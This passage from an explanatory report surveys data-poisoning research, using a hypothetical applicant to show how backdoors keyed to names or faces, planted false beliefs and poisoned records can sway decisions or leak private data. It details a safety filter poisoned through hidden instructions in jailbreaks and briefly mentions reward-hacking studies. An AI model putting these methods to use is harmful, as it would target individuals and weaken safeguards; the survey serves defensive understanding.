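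The false answers carried over to different kinds of question, though unevenly. On the hockey question, a poisoned model answered "ball" to a direct question and to a true-or-false one, but often failed to follow a fixed answer format when one was required. Training on English falsehoods also reduced the number of correct answers in Russian, but more of the errors there were unclear answers rather than the planted one. Early in training, the models could invent coherent reasons for a false answer. A chatbot trained to believe that Dana went bankrupt might likewise invent an explanation of how it happened.

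Performance on other tasks changed unevenly. Scores dropped sharply on a test of commonsense reasoning but stayed mostly stable on two tests of truthfulness and alignment, and the largest models got better at formal logic. Further into training, the models' explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Churina and colleagues trained the models only on these 52 facts, so some of this damage may come from the narrow training data. A developer updating a real model would mix in much other text, and false statements about one fact would rarely make up so much of the training data.

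### How damage grows with the poison rate

An attacker would like to change one belief without lowering the model's overall quality enough for anyone to notice. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied the overall damage. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, on clean text and compared poisoned models with matching clean ones. With a poison rate of ε, the relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law,

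Δ ≈ C ε^a

where C and the exponent a varied with model size and training time, and a was not a whole number.

In a smooth model, the exponent would normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the overall damage to a quarter. A small amount of poison, ε, shifts the best-fitting parameters in proportion to ε. But the clean model starts at a minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero, so a small change in the parameters raises the loss only in proportion to the square of that change.

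Halder and colleagues attribute the fractional exponents to the heavy tails of real data, in which rare examples carry much of the information. In their simplified model, the learner limits the influence of any extreme example. A looser limit preserves more of the rare genuine examples but also gives the poison more influence, and the best balance depends on ε. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, and 2 − 2/q when examples are plentiful. A smaller q means heavier tails. For q = 4, cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second.

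In the smooth case, the theory suggests why a planted belief can be hard to see in a model's overall quality, though it doesn't predict whether an attack on a chosen target will succeed. The clean model's loss on a particular false sentence about Dana isn't at a minimum, so a shift in the parameters can change it in proportion to ε, while the overall damage grows only with ε². At low poison rates, the loss on that sentence could therefore change far more than average quality does.

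The four studies report percentages that look comparable but describe different things:

| Study | What the poison rate is a share of | Target | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | All pretraining tokens | Companies | Preference between two names, before and after instruction tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues | All pretraining tokens | Products and general facts | Preference between two answers, after instruction tuning and DPO |
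| Churina and colleagues | Examples about 52 facts, in later training | General facts | Preference and written answers, during and after that training |
| Halder and colleagues | All pretraining tokens | None | Perplexity on clean text |

The 50% share in the experiment by Churina and colleagues would be impossible across a whole pretraining collection, but it could be quite realistic among the documents that mention Dana. None of the four planted a claim about a person.

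### From belief to decision

Suppose poisoning has led a model to give "Dana Orlic went bankrupt" a high probability, and a letting agent uses the model to rank applicants for a flat, including Orlic, without asking about bankruptcy. It is unclear whether the false claim would lower her ranking. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers planted a false claim about a named individual and then checked whether a model ranked that person lower for a job or a tenancy. Related tests give mixed evidence.

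Models can act on facts that appeared only in their training data, an ability called out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot that spoke German. When they later prompted the model to respond as that chatbot, it answered in German.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models use implanted claims in practical tasks. After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually applied the implanted claims, except when the claims were absurd. They also tended to keep the claims when a second model disputed them over four turns. Telling a model that someone had just trained it on something false only slightly reduced its belief, and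 longer reasoning made almost no difference. If a false claim about Dana took hold as firmly, asking the model to think carefully about her application probably wouldn't remove it.

Other beliefs had much less influence on behaviour. In *Guess the Capital*, the card game described earlier, models that almost always preferred a false capital when asked directly picked it only slightly more often than clean models did. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also suggests that a belief may not guide behaviour. Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways, but it didn't.

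A poisoned model can also give the right answer when asked directly but still act on the false one, which is more worrying for Dana. In a version of the card game with half as many planted statements, Tian and Rizoiu found many cases in which a poisoned model still preferred the true capital when asked directly. This was true in 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the right card to the planted one, and in 12 of 18 for a larger model. A chatbot could similarly say that it knows of no bankruptcy and still treat Dana as a worse risk.

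Correcting the fact didn't always correct the decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements in the training data with false ones, then trained the models on the truth. The models went back to preferring the right capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons, but picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same extra training picked it 88.4% of the time. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected models picked the right card 82.7% of the time. An outsider targeting Dana would be closer to this second case, since posting a false page doesn't remove the genuine ones.

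A model can also pick up a false claim from text that gets the number right. The misleading bushfire posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, when in fact they had charged 24 people over alleged deliberately lit fires and taken other legal action against the rest. Tian and Rizoiu tested the effects of the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" but gave the number as 24 led models to assert such arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the inflated number but accurate wording produced no such claims.

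In another test, a rule compared each model's answer for the number of charges with a threshold of 50 or 100. As training continued, the models nearly stopped answering 183, but their wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text also got 68 wrong, so the posts caused only some of the errors. A model might stop repeating the claim that Dana went bankrupt in 2019 but still give answers that imply she has money troubles, and someone checking for the exact claim would miss this.

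Research on hiring makes it plausible that such an impression could affect a ranking. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a pattern in several models' internal activity that corresponds to how expert a person seems. Directly strengthening or weakening this pattern changed hiring decisions. Poisoned text might shift the same pattern for one name, but the study didn't test that.

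*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models suggested different salaries when only the applicant's name changed. Those differences presumably come from associations between names and groups such as men and women, so the models needn't have known anything about the individual. The CV-screening attack in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* did change decisions through training, but it taught the model to refuse to summarise certain CVs rather than to believe something bad about the applicants.

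The false belief would lower Dana Orlic's ranking only if the model also connected the applicant with the person in the poisoned documents. That is easier with an unusual name than with a common one, and easier still if the documents mention her trade and town. Her application also contains evidence about her income and past tenancies, which could outweigh a weak belief from training. If the letting agent removes names before the model reads the applications, a claim attached only to her name is unlikely to affect her score.

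## Using a name or a face as a trigger

A planted belief that Dana Orlic went bankrupt can lose her the flat only if the model uses it when ranking her application. An attacker can skip that step by planting a backdoor with her name as the trigger, which means training the model to give one fixed response whenever her name appears, whatever else the application contains.

### How a model learns a backdoor

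Suppose the letting agent trains a model on 10,000 past applications, each with a decision to accept or reject. An attacker slips in 50 more. All 50 describe tenants with good incomes and references, contain the name Dana Orlic and end in a rejection. Elsewhere in the data, good incomes and references usually go with acceptance, so the model can lower its training loss by relying on the name to predict these rejections.

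Logistic regression shows why so few records can be enough. If the model predicts a probability p of rejection, the gradient of the loss for the weight on feature j is

Σ (p_i − y_i) x_ij

Here y_i is 1 if application i ended in rejection and 0 if it didn't, and x_ij is 1 if the application has feature j and 0 otherwise. No genuine application contains Dana's name, so all 10,000 add zero to the sum for that feature. In each poisoned one, p_i is less than 1 and y_i is 1, so the gradient is negative and every training step raises the weight on the name. Only a general penalty on large weights, if the developer uses one, counteracts this. The weight on a good income hardly moves, because thousands of genuine records offset the effect of the poisoned ones. Neural networks don't keep a separate weight for each name, but they learn the same sort of shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in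 the training data without being a reason for it.

Testing the model on held-out applications won't reveal the backdoor if none of them comes from someone named Dana Orlic. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on removing backdoors, describes a backdoored face-recognition model that was 97.8% accurate on ordinary pictures, but in the backdoor test always identified people wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the person the attacker had chosen.

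Researchers often use a strange string of characters or a visual mark as the trigger, so that nobody sets it off by accident. If the trigger is Dana's name, it is already on her form and in her references, so the attacker doesn't need to know that she has applied. The agent could expose the backdoor by testing her name, but has no reason to pick hers out of millions.

Names are also imprecise triggers. Another Dana Orlic would get the same rejection, while an application from "D. Orlic" might escape it. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that strings resembling the trigger didn't activate it. But their triggers weren't names, and a model may well treat a shortened name as referring to the same person.

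### Glasses, faces and James Bond

The early experiments on faces were about break-ins. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) imagined an attacker who wants a door camera to mistake him for an employee with access. He doesn't know the model or its training data, but he can add a few pictures to that data. The researchers edited a pair of glasses onto the faces in 57 pictures of various people, labelled them all as one chosen person, and added them to a training set of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. The resulting model identified about 90% of faces with those glasses as the chosen person. Other glasses had no effect, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without the added pictures.

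Real glasses worked less consistently. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles each. When the friends wore sunglasses, the attack succeeded in every photograph of two of them with 40 poisoned pictures in the training data, but it still failed in some photographs of the other three with 200.

A second experiment is closer to an attack on a third party, because the trigger was a face. The researchers took one photograph, made five copies with slight random changes to the pixels, and labelled them as somebody else. In all ten trials, each with a different photograph and label, the trained model gave the wrong identity for the original and for 20 new copies. An attacker could use the same method to make a shop's cameras identify Dana as a banned customer. However, the researchers tested the model only on the original photograph and altered copies of it. A shop camera would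 take a new photograph, in different light and from another angle, so five poisoned pictures might not be enough.

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used the phrase "James Bond" as a trigger in text. The poisoned model judged sentences such as "James Bond is awful" to be positive, while its accuracy on other text didn't change. The poisoned sentences never contained the phrase, so a developer who searched the training data for it would find nothing wrong. One poisoned sentence was the near-nonsense "J flows brilliant is great". The method picks words by calculating how training on them would change the model, much as gradient matching does for pictures. An attacker could presumably choose the opposite label and make the model treat every mention of a person as negative.

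Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, planted the same trigger, "James Bond", in models that follow written instructions. When they asked a poisoned model whether a text was toxic or insulting, it labelled texts containing the trigger as harmless. If the trigger were a real person's name, that person would lose protection. A social network using such a model might remove threats against everyone except her, and she would have no way of knowing why her complaints had no effect.

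### A safety filter that rejected one name

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, made a safety filter reject harmless questions because they named a particular product. Such a filter is a separate model that blocks unsafe requests to a chatbot. Some developers, including Anthropic for some of its safeguards, update the filter by collecting jailbreaks (requests worded to get round the safety rules), asking a language model to write variants of them, and retraining the filter on the variants as examples of unsafe requests. Anyone who can submit a jailbreak therefore has some influence over the training data.

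Huang and colleagues simulated this process with Meta's Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter filter. They hid instructions in 18 jailbreaks, which led the variant-writing model to produce harmless questions about ChatGPT instead. These questions entered the filter's training set labelled as unsafe and made up at most 1% of its 6,000 examples. The retrained filter rejected 95% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT and fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini.

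The attack was so selective because the poisoned questions came from the same collection as the filter's safe examples. In an earlier version, the researchers used invented questions, and the filter rejected nearly everything about ChatGPT but also 48% of the questions about Claude. They then took real questions from the collection and inserted the word "ChatGPT", so that the safe and unsafe questions were alike except for that word. The rejection rate for Claude fell to 19%, while the rate for ChatGPT was still 98%. The effect on other products varied a good deal between settings. When the researchers trained in smaller batches, attacks on Claude or Gemini made the filter reject 97% to 98% of the intended questions, but also 30% to 56% of questions about the other two products.

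If the same thing happened with Dana's name, the filter would block a landlord's request for a chatbot to summarise her application, and would block her own questions whenever she gave her name. The landlord would learn nothing false about her, but might take a safety warning as a bad sign. This would resemble the attack in which a screening model refused to summarise the CVs of one university's graduates, except that the filter would block the request before the chatbot read it.

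Huang and colleagues tested only three product names, each a single word familiar to recent models. "Dana Orlic" is a rare two-word name, and the filter might attach the rejection to "Dana" and block many other people named Dana. The attack also depended on the hidden instructions, and without them its success rate fell to between 6% and 9.5%. In a related attack on legal questions, a variant-writing model trained to ignore such instructions cut the rejection rate from 98% to zero, although the researchers expect better-hidden instructions to get through.

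The researchers also made a filter too lenient by using a trigger that did not appear in the injected examples. They took harmless conversations that mentioned Harry Potter characters, removed the references and added what remained to the unsafe examples, so the characters appeared only in safe material. The poisoned filter passed 87% of harmful requests that opened with a sentence full of the characters' names, compared with 6% for a clean filter. The researchers think this works best with subjects that a model already knows well from pretraining. It might therefore work better against celebrities than private people, for example by letting through requests for abusive material about a celebrity.

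### Why 250 documents can be plenty or far too few

Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their gibberish backdoor. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor in agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agents download and run the attacker's program, but it had almost no effect with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues had used, or with 200 times as many.

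| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after the trigger | Gibberish | One specific command |
| Poisoned documents | Ordinary text, the trigger, then gibberish | Prose stating that the trigger calls for the command |
| Training before the test | Pretraining only | Pretraining, then three more stages on clean data |
| What counts as success | Perplexity rises by more than 50 on average | The command appears in at least one of 32 tries |
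| Result | 250 documents worked at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters | In a 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents worked on 1.4% of prompts and 50,000 on 0.8% |

Part of the gap comes from counting documents rather than tokens. Documents in the earlier study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The newer documents had only about 200 tokens each, judging by their share of the training text, so 2,500 of them contained roughly 500,000, a similar dose. But 50,000 of the newer documents contained about 10 million tokens and did no better, so length isn't the main reason for the gap.

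The behaviours differ more. The first backdoor can succeed with almost any gibberish, since that raises perplexity, while the second requires a working command with one exact web address. The first test also closely repeated the training documents, with ordinary text followed by the trigger. In the second, the model had read about a rule and had to apply it in a conversation format that the poison never used. Documents that did imitate such conversations were even less effective. At the highest dose, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate for the same trigger was 0.0% with these documents, compared with 10.5% with the prose.

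The measurements don't support the conclusion that later clean training removed the backdoor. In the run with 2,500 documents, the success rate was 0.1% straight after pretraining and 1.4% at the end. At the highest dose, it rose sharply when the model first learned the conversation format, then changed little. Zhang and colleagues had also found that a gibberish backdoor could survive later training. Continued pretraining on clean text did slowly weaken Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, so clean training can have an effect, but the kind of behaviour the backdoor triggers probably matters more here.

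Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 tries, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. That method is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but Dana may have only one application. The success rates per try were 0.07% with 2,500 poisoned documents and 0.04% with 50,000. Each figure comes from a single training run, though. In one other run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents and a smaller amount of clean text reached 20.8%. That might mean that the poison rate matters for complicated behaviours, or it might be chance. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the five runs produced the command.

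Hu and colleagues also tried using a company's name in a file path as the trigger. This works much more like a person's name, because it would turn up on the company's computers without any help from the attacker. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, this trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 10.5% for a rare string that the attacker would have to plant. Per try, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The trigger worked equally well with file paths that weren't in the poison, so the model had learned to react to the company's name rather than to particular paths.

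The comparison isn't quite fair, because the test requests differed too. The requests with the company's name asked for help setting something up, which naturally involves downloading a program, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as listing files. But an attacker who targets a person might have the same advantage, since rejection is a natural response to an application. The amount of poisoned data is a bigger obstacle. A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, and to get that many included at the rate for comments, an attacker would have to try to poison about 380 million web pages. With 2,500 documents, the company-name trigger never worked in either of the two smaller models after full training.

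A verdict on a person falls between these two behaviours. "Reject" is a much simpler output than a command, but it has to appear in a finished chatbot, and no published test seems to have measured how many pretraining documents that would take. An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data has a far easier task. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) taught models to answer "Sure" whenever a request ended with a chosen word, which could be common or rare. About 50 poisoned examples were enough in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

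### When clean data strengthens the trigger

In the experiment with the user called Michael, the model began answering him in German only after Clarke and colleagues had added clean examples. Their regression model gives the expected strength of the backdoor as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

L is the share of the hidden trait that appears when the name does. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task without the name). The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger, because a name is a small part of a prompt. For illustration, they set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%, and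 adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, L stays at 3%.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. The model produced no German when the researchers replaced the clean number sequences with general instructions, or when they removed every name from the original mixture. However, the formula does not account for a sharp threshold. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones made the model answer Michael in German 18% of the time, but 400 had no effect. According to the formula, that reduction should have made little difference. The threshold seems to depend on how many poisoned examples fall into each training batch. When the researchers cut the batch size from 128 to 64 or less, 500 poisoned examples also had no effect.

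The effect doesn't depend on number sequences. In another test, 600 poisoned examples showed Michael asking for a bird and getting an obsolete name from an 1838 book. A model trained only on these examples seldom sounded like someone from the nineteenth century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got current bird names, the model sounded that way in 71.9% of its answers to Michael on general subjects, though the automatic judge that scored the answers was lenient.

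For someone in Dana's position, the matching clean data would already exist, because a letting agent's genuine applications use the same forms as the poisoned ones but carry other names. Collecting more of them could help the model learn that her name is what matters. Testing a suspicious batch of records by training on it alone might also reveal nothing. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned records. With the illustrative constants, twenty give an L of about 1%, however much clean data surrounds them.

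The choice of name can matter too. Clarke and colleagues trained one model on five names at once, each paired with its own language. With Wilhelm, Pierre, Carlos, Juma and Dmitri, the model learned all five pairings, though its Swahili for Juma was only repetitive text. When the names were common American ones, it learned only the German and French pairings. In all these experiments the name belonged to the user, who gave it at the start of the message. Dana would usually be someone the user was asking about, with her name in the middle of a document, and the researchers didn't test that case.

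## Poisoning that exposes a person's private facts

Suppose a clinic trains a model on the records of its epilepsy patients, including Dana Orlic. An attacker who can add records to the training set could use them to make the model reveal a private fact about her.

Models leak some of their training data even when no attacker has poisoned it, because they tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Three kinds of attack exploit this. Membership inference works out whether a person's record was in the training data. Attribute inference fills in an unknown field of a record that the attacker otherwise knows, such as whether the person is married. Data extraction recovers text from the training data, such as an account number.

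Anyone who learns that Dana's record is in the clinic's data also learns her diagnosis, because everyone in that data has epilepsy. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few poisoned records can make all three attacks far more effective.

### Making one record the deciding vote

Tramèr and colleagues describe the problem as a game. A challenger draws a training set D and picks a target z from a set of possibilities U. The challenger then trains a model on D ∪ {z} and lets the attacker query it. The attacker wins by guessing z. For membership inference, U contains only Dana's record and "no record". For attribute inference, it contains one version of her record for each value of the unknown field. For extraction, it contains every value the secret could have.

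The poisoned game adds one step before training, in which the attacker submits a set of records D_adv. The challenger then trains on D ∪ D_adv ∪ {z}. The attacker can submit records only once and has no other influence on the training.

The attacker needs to tell whether the clinic supplied Dana's record, so the poisoned records should make her genuine record affect the model as much as possible. Adding many copies of her record would not help, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the clinic had supplied it.

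With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the attacker can determine with certainty whether a person's record is in the training data. Suppose the clinic's model predicts whether a drug will work from the results of the five most similar patients, and the drug worked for Dana. The attacker adds four exact copies of her record, two labelled "worked" and two "failed", and a fifth record, very slightly different from hers, labelled "failed". The attacker then asks the model for a prediction about Dana. If her genuine record is in the data, the five nearest neighbours are that record and the four copies, and the model predicts "worked" by 3 votes to 2. If it isn't, the altered record is the fifth neighbour, and the model predicts "failed" by 3 votes to 2. This works as long as no other patient's record is closer to Dana's than the altered one.

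### Mislabelled copies

Simple poison also works on neural networks, even though they don't count votes. The attacker adds several copies of the target's record, all with the same wrong label, and the model learns to predict that label for the record. If the genuine record is also in the data, its correct label conflicts with the copies, and the model's confidence in the wrong label is noticeably lower.

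Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a picture of a ship. Without poison, models that had trained on the picture gave the label "ship" a probability of 99.99% to 100%, and models that hadn't gave it 99.98% to 100%. The two cases were almost impossible to tell apart. With 16 mislabelled copies of the picture in the training data, the range was 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had trained on the correctly labelled picture and 0% to 2.4% for models that hadn't. Any probability above 2.4% therefore showed that the model had trained on it.

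The researchers tested 250 pictures from CIFAR-10. With eight mislabelled copies of each, the attack detected 59% of the pictures that were in the training data, compared with 7% without poison. In both cases, it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the pictures that weren't in the data. Eight copies were about 0.03% of the training set. Attacking all 250 pictures at once took up to 4,000 poisoned pictures, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%.

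False positives matter a lot when only a small share of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose one in a hundred people like Dana is in the clinic's training set. Without poison, an attack that caught half the members also flagged 24% of non-members, so a positive result would raise the probability that she is a member from 1% to about 2%. With poison, the attack flagged 0.05% of non-members, and a positive result would raise the probability to about 91%.

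Having an ordinary record does little to protect a person. Unusual examples are the easiest to detect without poison, but an attacker can make an ordinary example unusual by adding mislabelled copies of it to the training data. Four copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43% for the 5% of pictures that had been hardest to detect without poison.

The attacker needs to know a lot about the target, and someone who already had Dana's complete medical file wouldn't need the attack. But when Tramèr and colleagues gave the attacker a similar-looking picture instead of the exact one, the detection rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. It is unclear whether a roughly correct medical record would work as well.

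Mislabelled copies also work on loan and health records. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, attacked TabPFN, the model that reads a table of labelled rows when it makes a prediction. They measured how often the attack detected that a person's row was in the table, at a false-positive rate of 1%. On 1,000 German credit records, the detection rate rose from 4.7% to 61.4% with five mislabelled copies and to 99.8% with 20. In a diabetes dataset, five copies raised it only from 6.6% to 9.1%, but 20 raised it to 98.2%. For blood donors, 20 copies gave a rate of only 15%. Alparslan reversed many of TabPFN's predictions with a single mislabelled copy, so an attack meant to get Dana refused could also reveal that the lender holds her record.

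Hiding the model's probabilities doesn't stop these attacks. With TabPFN, the attacker can keep adding mislabelled copies of a record until its predicted label changes. This takes more copies if the genuine record is in the table. *Chameleon* (2023) also used poisoning to increase leakage from models that return only a label.

Attackers who don't know the target's details can try to expose a whole group. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, added 1,000 mislabelled pictures of aeroplanes to 10,000 genuine training pictures. They then used a test that scores how likely a picture is to have been in the training data. The probability that it scored a random aeroplane picture from the training data above one from outside it rose from 0.69 to 0.93. They also developed a clean-label version, in which the added pictures are correctly labelled.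 Tramèr and colleagues considered two parties, such as hospitals, that train a model together without showing each other their records. A dishonest party that mislabelled its entire half of the data raised the share of the other's records that could be identified as training data from 9% to 16%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Cryptography that hides the records during training doesn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the finished model.

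### Missing fields and secret numbers

For attribute inference, the attacker adds mislabelled copies of both possible versions of a person's record, one for each value of the private field. The copies make the model do badly on both versions, but the genuine record in the training data makes it do less badly on the true one. Tramèr and colleagues tried to infer people's gender from a model trained on the UCI Adult data to predict income. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 1% of the women without poison and 30% with 16 poisoned records per person. Without poison, the attack did worse than guessing from the statistical links between gender and the other fields.

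For extraction, they inserted a passage ending in a random six-digit number into about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, then trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on the result. The attacker knows the rest of the passage but not the number, and ranks all million possibilities by the probability the model assigns to each. Any language model will assign a higher probability to a number like 123456 than to 418463, so the attacker corrects for this with models trained on similar text without the secret.

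The poison repeats the passage with a row of zeros in place of the secret. The model becomes confident in the zeros, so the one genuine continuation stands out more. When the attacker had also chosen the passage that came before the secret, 64 insertions cut the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230. Choosing that passage is a demanding condition, though an attacker might meet it by designing the form that people fill in. The researchers measure leakage by

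exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

so each additional bit halves the number of guesses. When the attacker couldn't choose the passage, 64 insertions raised average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, which cuts the guesses by a factor of about 3.5. The insertions made up 0.3% of the text, far more than an outsider could expect to place in a pretraining collection.

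### Personal details in newer language models

The poison and the secret can enter the model at different stages of training. Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*Teach LLMs to Phish*, 2024) put the poison in the pretraining data and the secret in the later fine-tuning data. The attacker needs only a rough idea of what the secret will look like. If it might appear in a user's biography, for instance, the poison can consist of invented biographies of public figures. The model could then memorise a secret it saw only once. The attack recovered more than 10% of secrets, and in some settings as many as 50%.

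*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for an attacker who knows the format of a record and the text around the secret. In its example, the training data contain a sentence giving one person's US Social Security number. The attacker adds 100 similar sentences with random wrong numbers. Each begins with a few tokens chosen by gradient matching, so that ordinary training on the sentence makes its wrong number less probable when those tokens are absent. Training on the genuine sentence raises the true number's probability, leaving it far more probable than the alternatives.

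The researchers planted 100 made-up secrets and counted how many the model assigned a probability above 50%. An attacker could usually recover such a secret in a couple of tries. Without poisoning, at most 1% of the secrets exceeded 50% in any model. With poisoning, the share was 54% in the smallest model (82 million parameters), 76% in one with 355 million, and 98% to 100% in three Llama models with 1 to 13 billion. Models that read images of medical forms revealed 83% to 90% of the invented patients' secrets.

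The experimental conditions helped the attacker considerably. The models went through the training data, including every secret, 20 times, whereas a web page may pass through pretraining only once or a few times. The attacker also prepared the poison on a model of the same design as the developer's. The attack also needed roughly the right amount of poison. In a test with one secret, the secret's probability reached 0.44 with 100 poisoned sentences but only 0.09 with 50, and adding 500 or 1,000 also weakened the attack.

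In shared training, where a dishonest member can also tamper with its parameter changes, one dishonest member out of ten was enough to make the shared model assign a probability above 50% to between 83% and 100% of the other members' secrets. Of the four defences Al Mamun and colleagues tried, one excluded the dishonest member without rejecting any honest ones.

Furukawa and Oprea assume an attacker who knows much less. In their attack on donated conversations, the attacker knows only the general subject of the data, such as mathematics, and sees only the text the finished model produces. Each poisoned example is a request for a question on some topic, answered with a suitable question. Fine-tuning on these examples makes the model more likely to answer such requests with questions that other people contributed.

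With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other people's questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in one model and from 1.90% to 5.85% in another. The effect varied widely between models. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate rose from 1.21% to 5.53% in a third model but only from 1.19% to 1.28% in a fourth. The attack was usually weaker when the attacker could write only the user's side of the conversation.

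The recovered questions concerned mathematics and programming, but people who consult a health chatbot may include private details in their questions. Still, an attacker couldn't easily use this method against Dana specifically. The researchers requested about 40,000 answers across some 400 topics and, in the best case with 100 poisoned examples, recovered roughly 400 genuine questions. An attacker who found a question about Dana's seizures among the answers would have trouble telling whether she had written it or the model had invented it.

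### What differential privacy still guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the distribution of trained models, whatever the other records are. The limit holds even when some of those records are poisoned, so Tramèr and colleagues expect differential privacy to stop their attack. A smaller value of its parameter, ε, means a stricter limit.

Al Mamun and colleagues report that differentially private training stopped a model from generating the secret, but that another way of querying the model got round this protection. They conclude that differential privacy, as developers currently use it, doesn't defend against their attack. They base this on a test of one secret in one small model with 124 million parameters. In the table, validation loss measures how badly the model predicts new text, and the third column compares the attack's score for the true secret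 with its scores for wrong candidates.

| ε | Validation loss | True secret's score, in standard deviations above the average wrong candidate | Rank of true secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50 |
| Infinite (some noise) | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5 |
| Infinite (less noise) | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| Infinite (least noise) | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

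The attack ranked the true secret first only when ε was infinite, meaning that training added too little noise to guarantee any privacy. At an ε of 10 or 100, the true secret scored below the average wrong candidate. It still ranked in the top 100, but a candidate that far below average can't be near the top of a long list, so the list must have been short. An ε of 500 is finite but guarantees almost no privacy in practice.

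These results don't break the guarantee, but they show how much it can hurt a model's performance. At an ε of 10, the model predicted text very badly. Clean models trained with the same noise did about as badly, so the noise was the cause, not the poison. A developer might be tempted to use the same training method with much less noise and still advertise the model as private, so judging that claim requires knowing the value of ε.

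*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tests differential privacy against an attacker who supplies the model that a developer later fine-tunes. The defence sharply reduced the amount of fine-tuning data the attacker could extract, even at an ε of 100, but the paper concludes that the loss of quality and the extra computation make it impractical.

Wahdany and colleagues protected their tables by splitting the records among several copies of the model and using the copies' noisy votes to label artificial records. Only those artificial records went into the final model. At an ε of 10, membership inference on the German credit data did little better than chance, though the researchers tested this defence only against an attacker who adds no poison. The defence also reduced the model's balanced accuracy from 67.2% to at best 56.5%, where guessing scores 50%, and a lender would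 probably not accept that loss.

The usual guarantee also covers one record at a time. If Dana's account number appears in 20 of the lender's records, the protection for that number is much weaker.

### Membership tests as evidence

People can also use membership inference to hold a company to account. Dana might use it to try to prove that a company trained a language model on her medical notes without permission, and a judge might rely on the result. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone else could poison the training data to make such a test give the wrong answer.

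Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as being in the data. A paraphrase of Dana's notes could expose her as much as the original, so some researchers count a text as a member if the training set contains anything sufficiently similar, such as a text that shares a run of seven tokens with it. But the tests measure a text's effect on the model, which doesn't match any such definition exactly. An attacker can write texts that fall just outside the definition but affect the model much as the target text would, so the test wrongly reports the target as a member. The attacker can also replace a similar text with one that still meets the definition but has little of the same effect, so the test misses a real member. Ten poisoned texts were enough to fake membership and one was enough to hide it, although hiding it requires changing text already in the data.

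The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on 100,000 ordinary texts and 500 texts of the kind that contain personal details. Before poisoning, the best test for whether a text was used in training scored a random training text above a random unused text 64.7% of the time (guessing would give 50%). After poisoning, it did so only 8.9% of the time, so it was usually wrong. Combining several tests to judge whether a whole dataset was used in training also failed.

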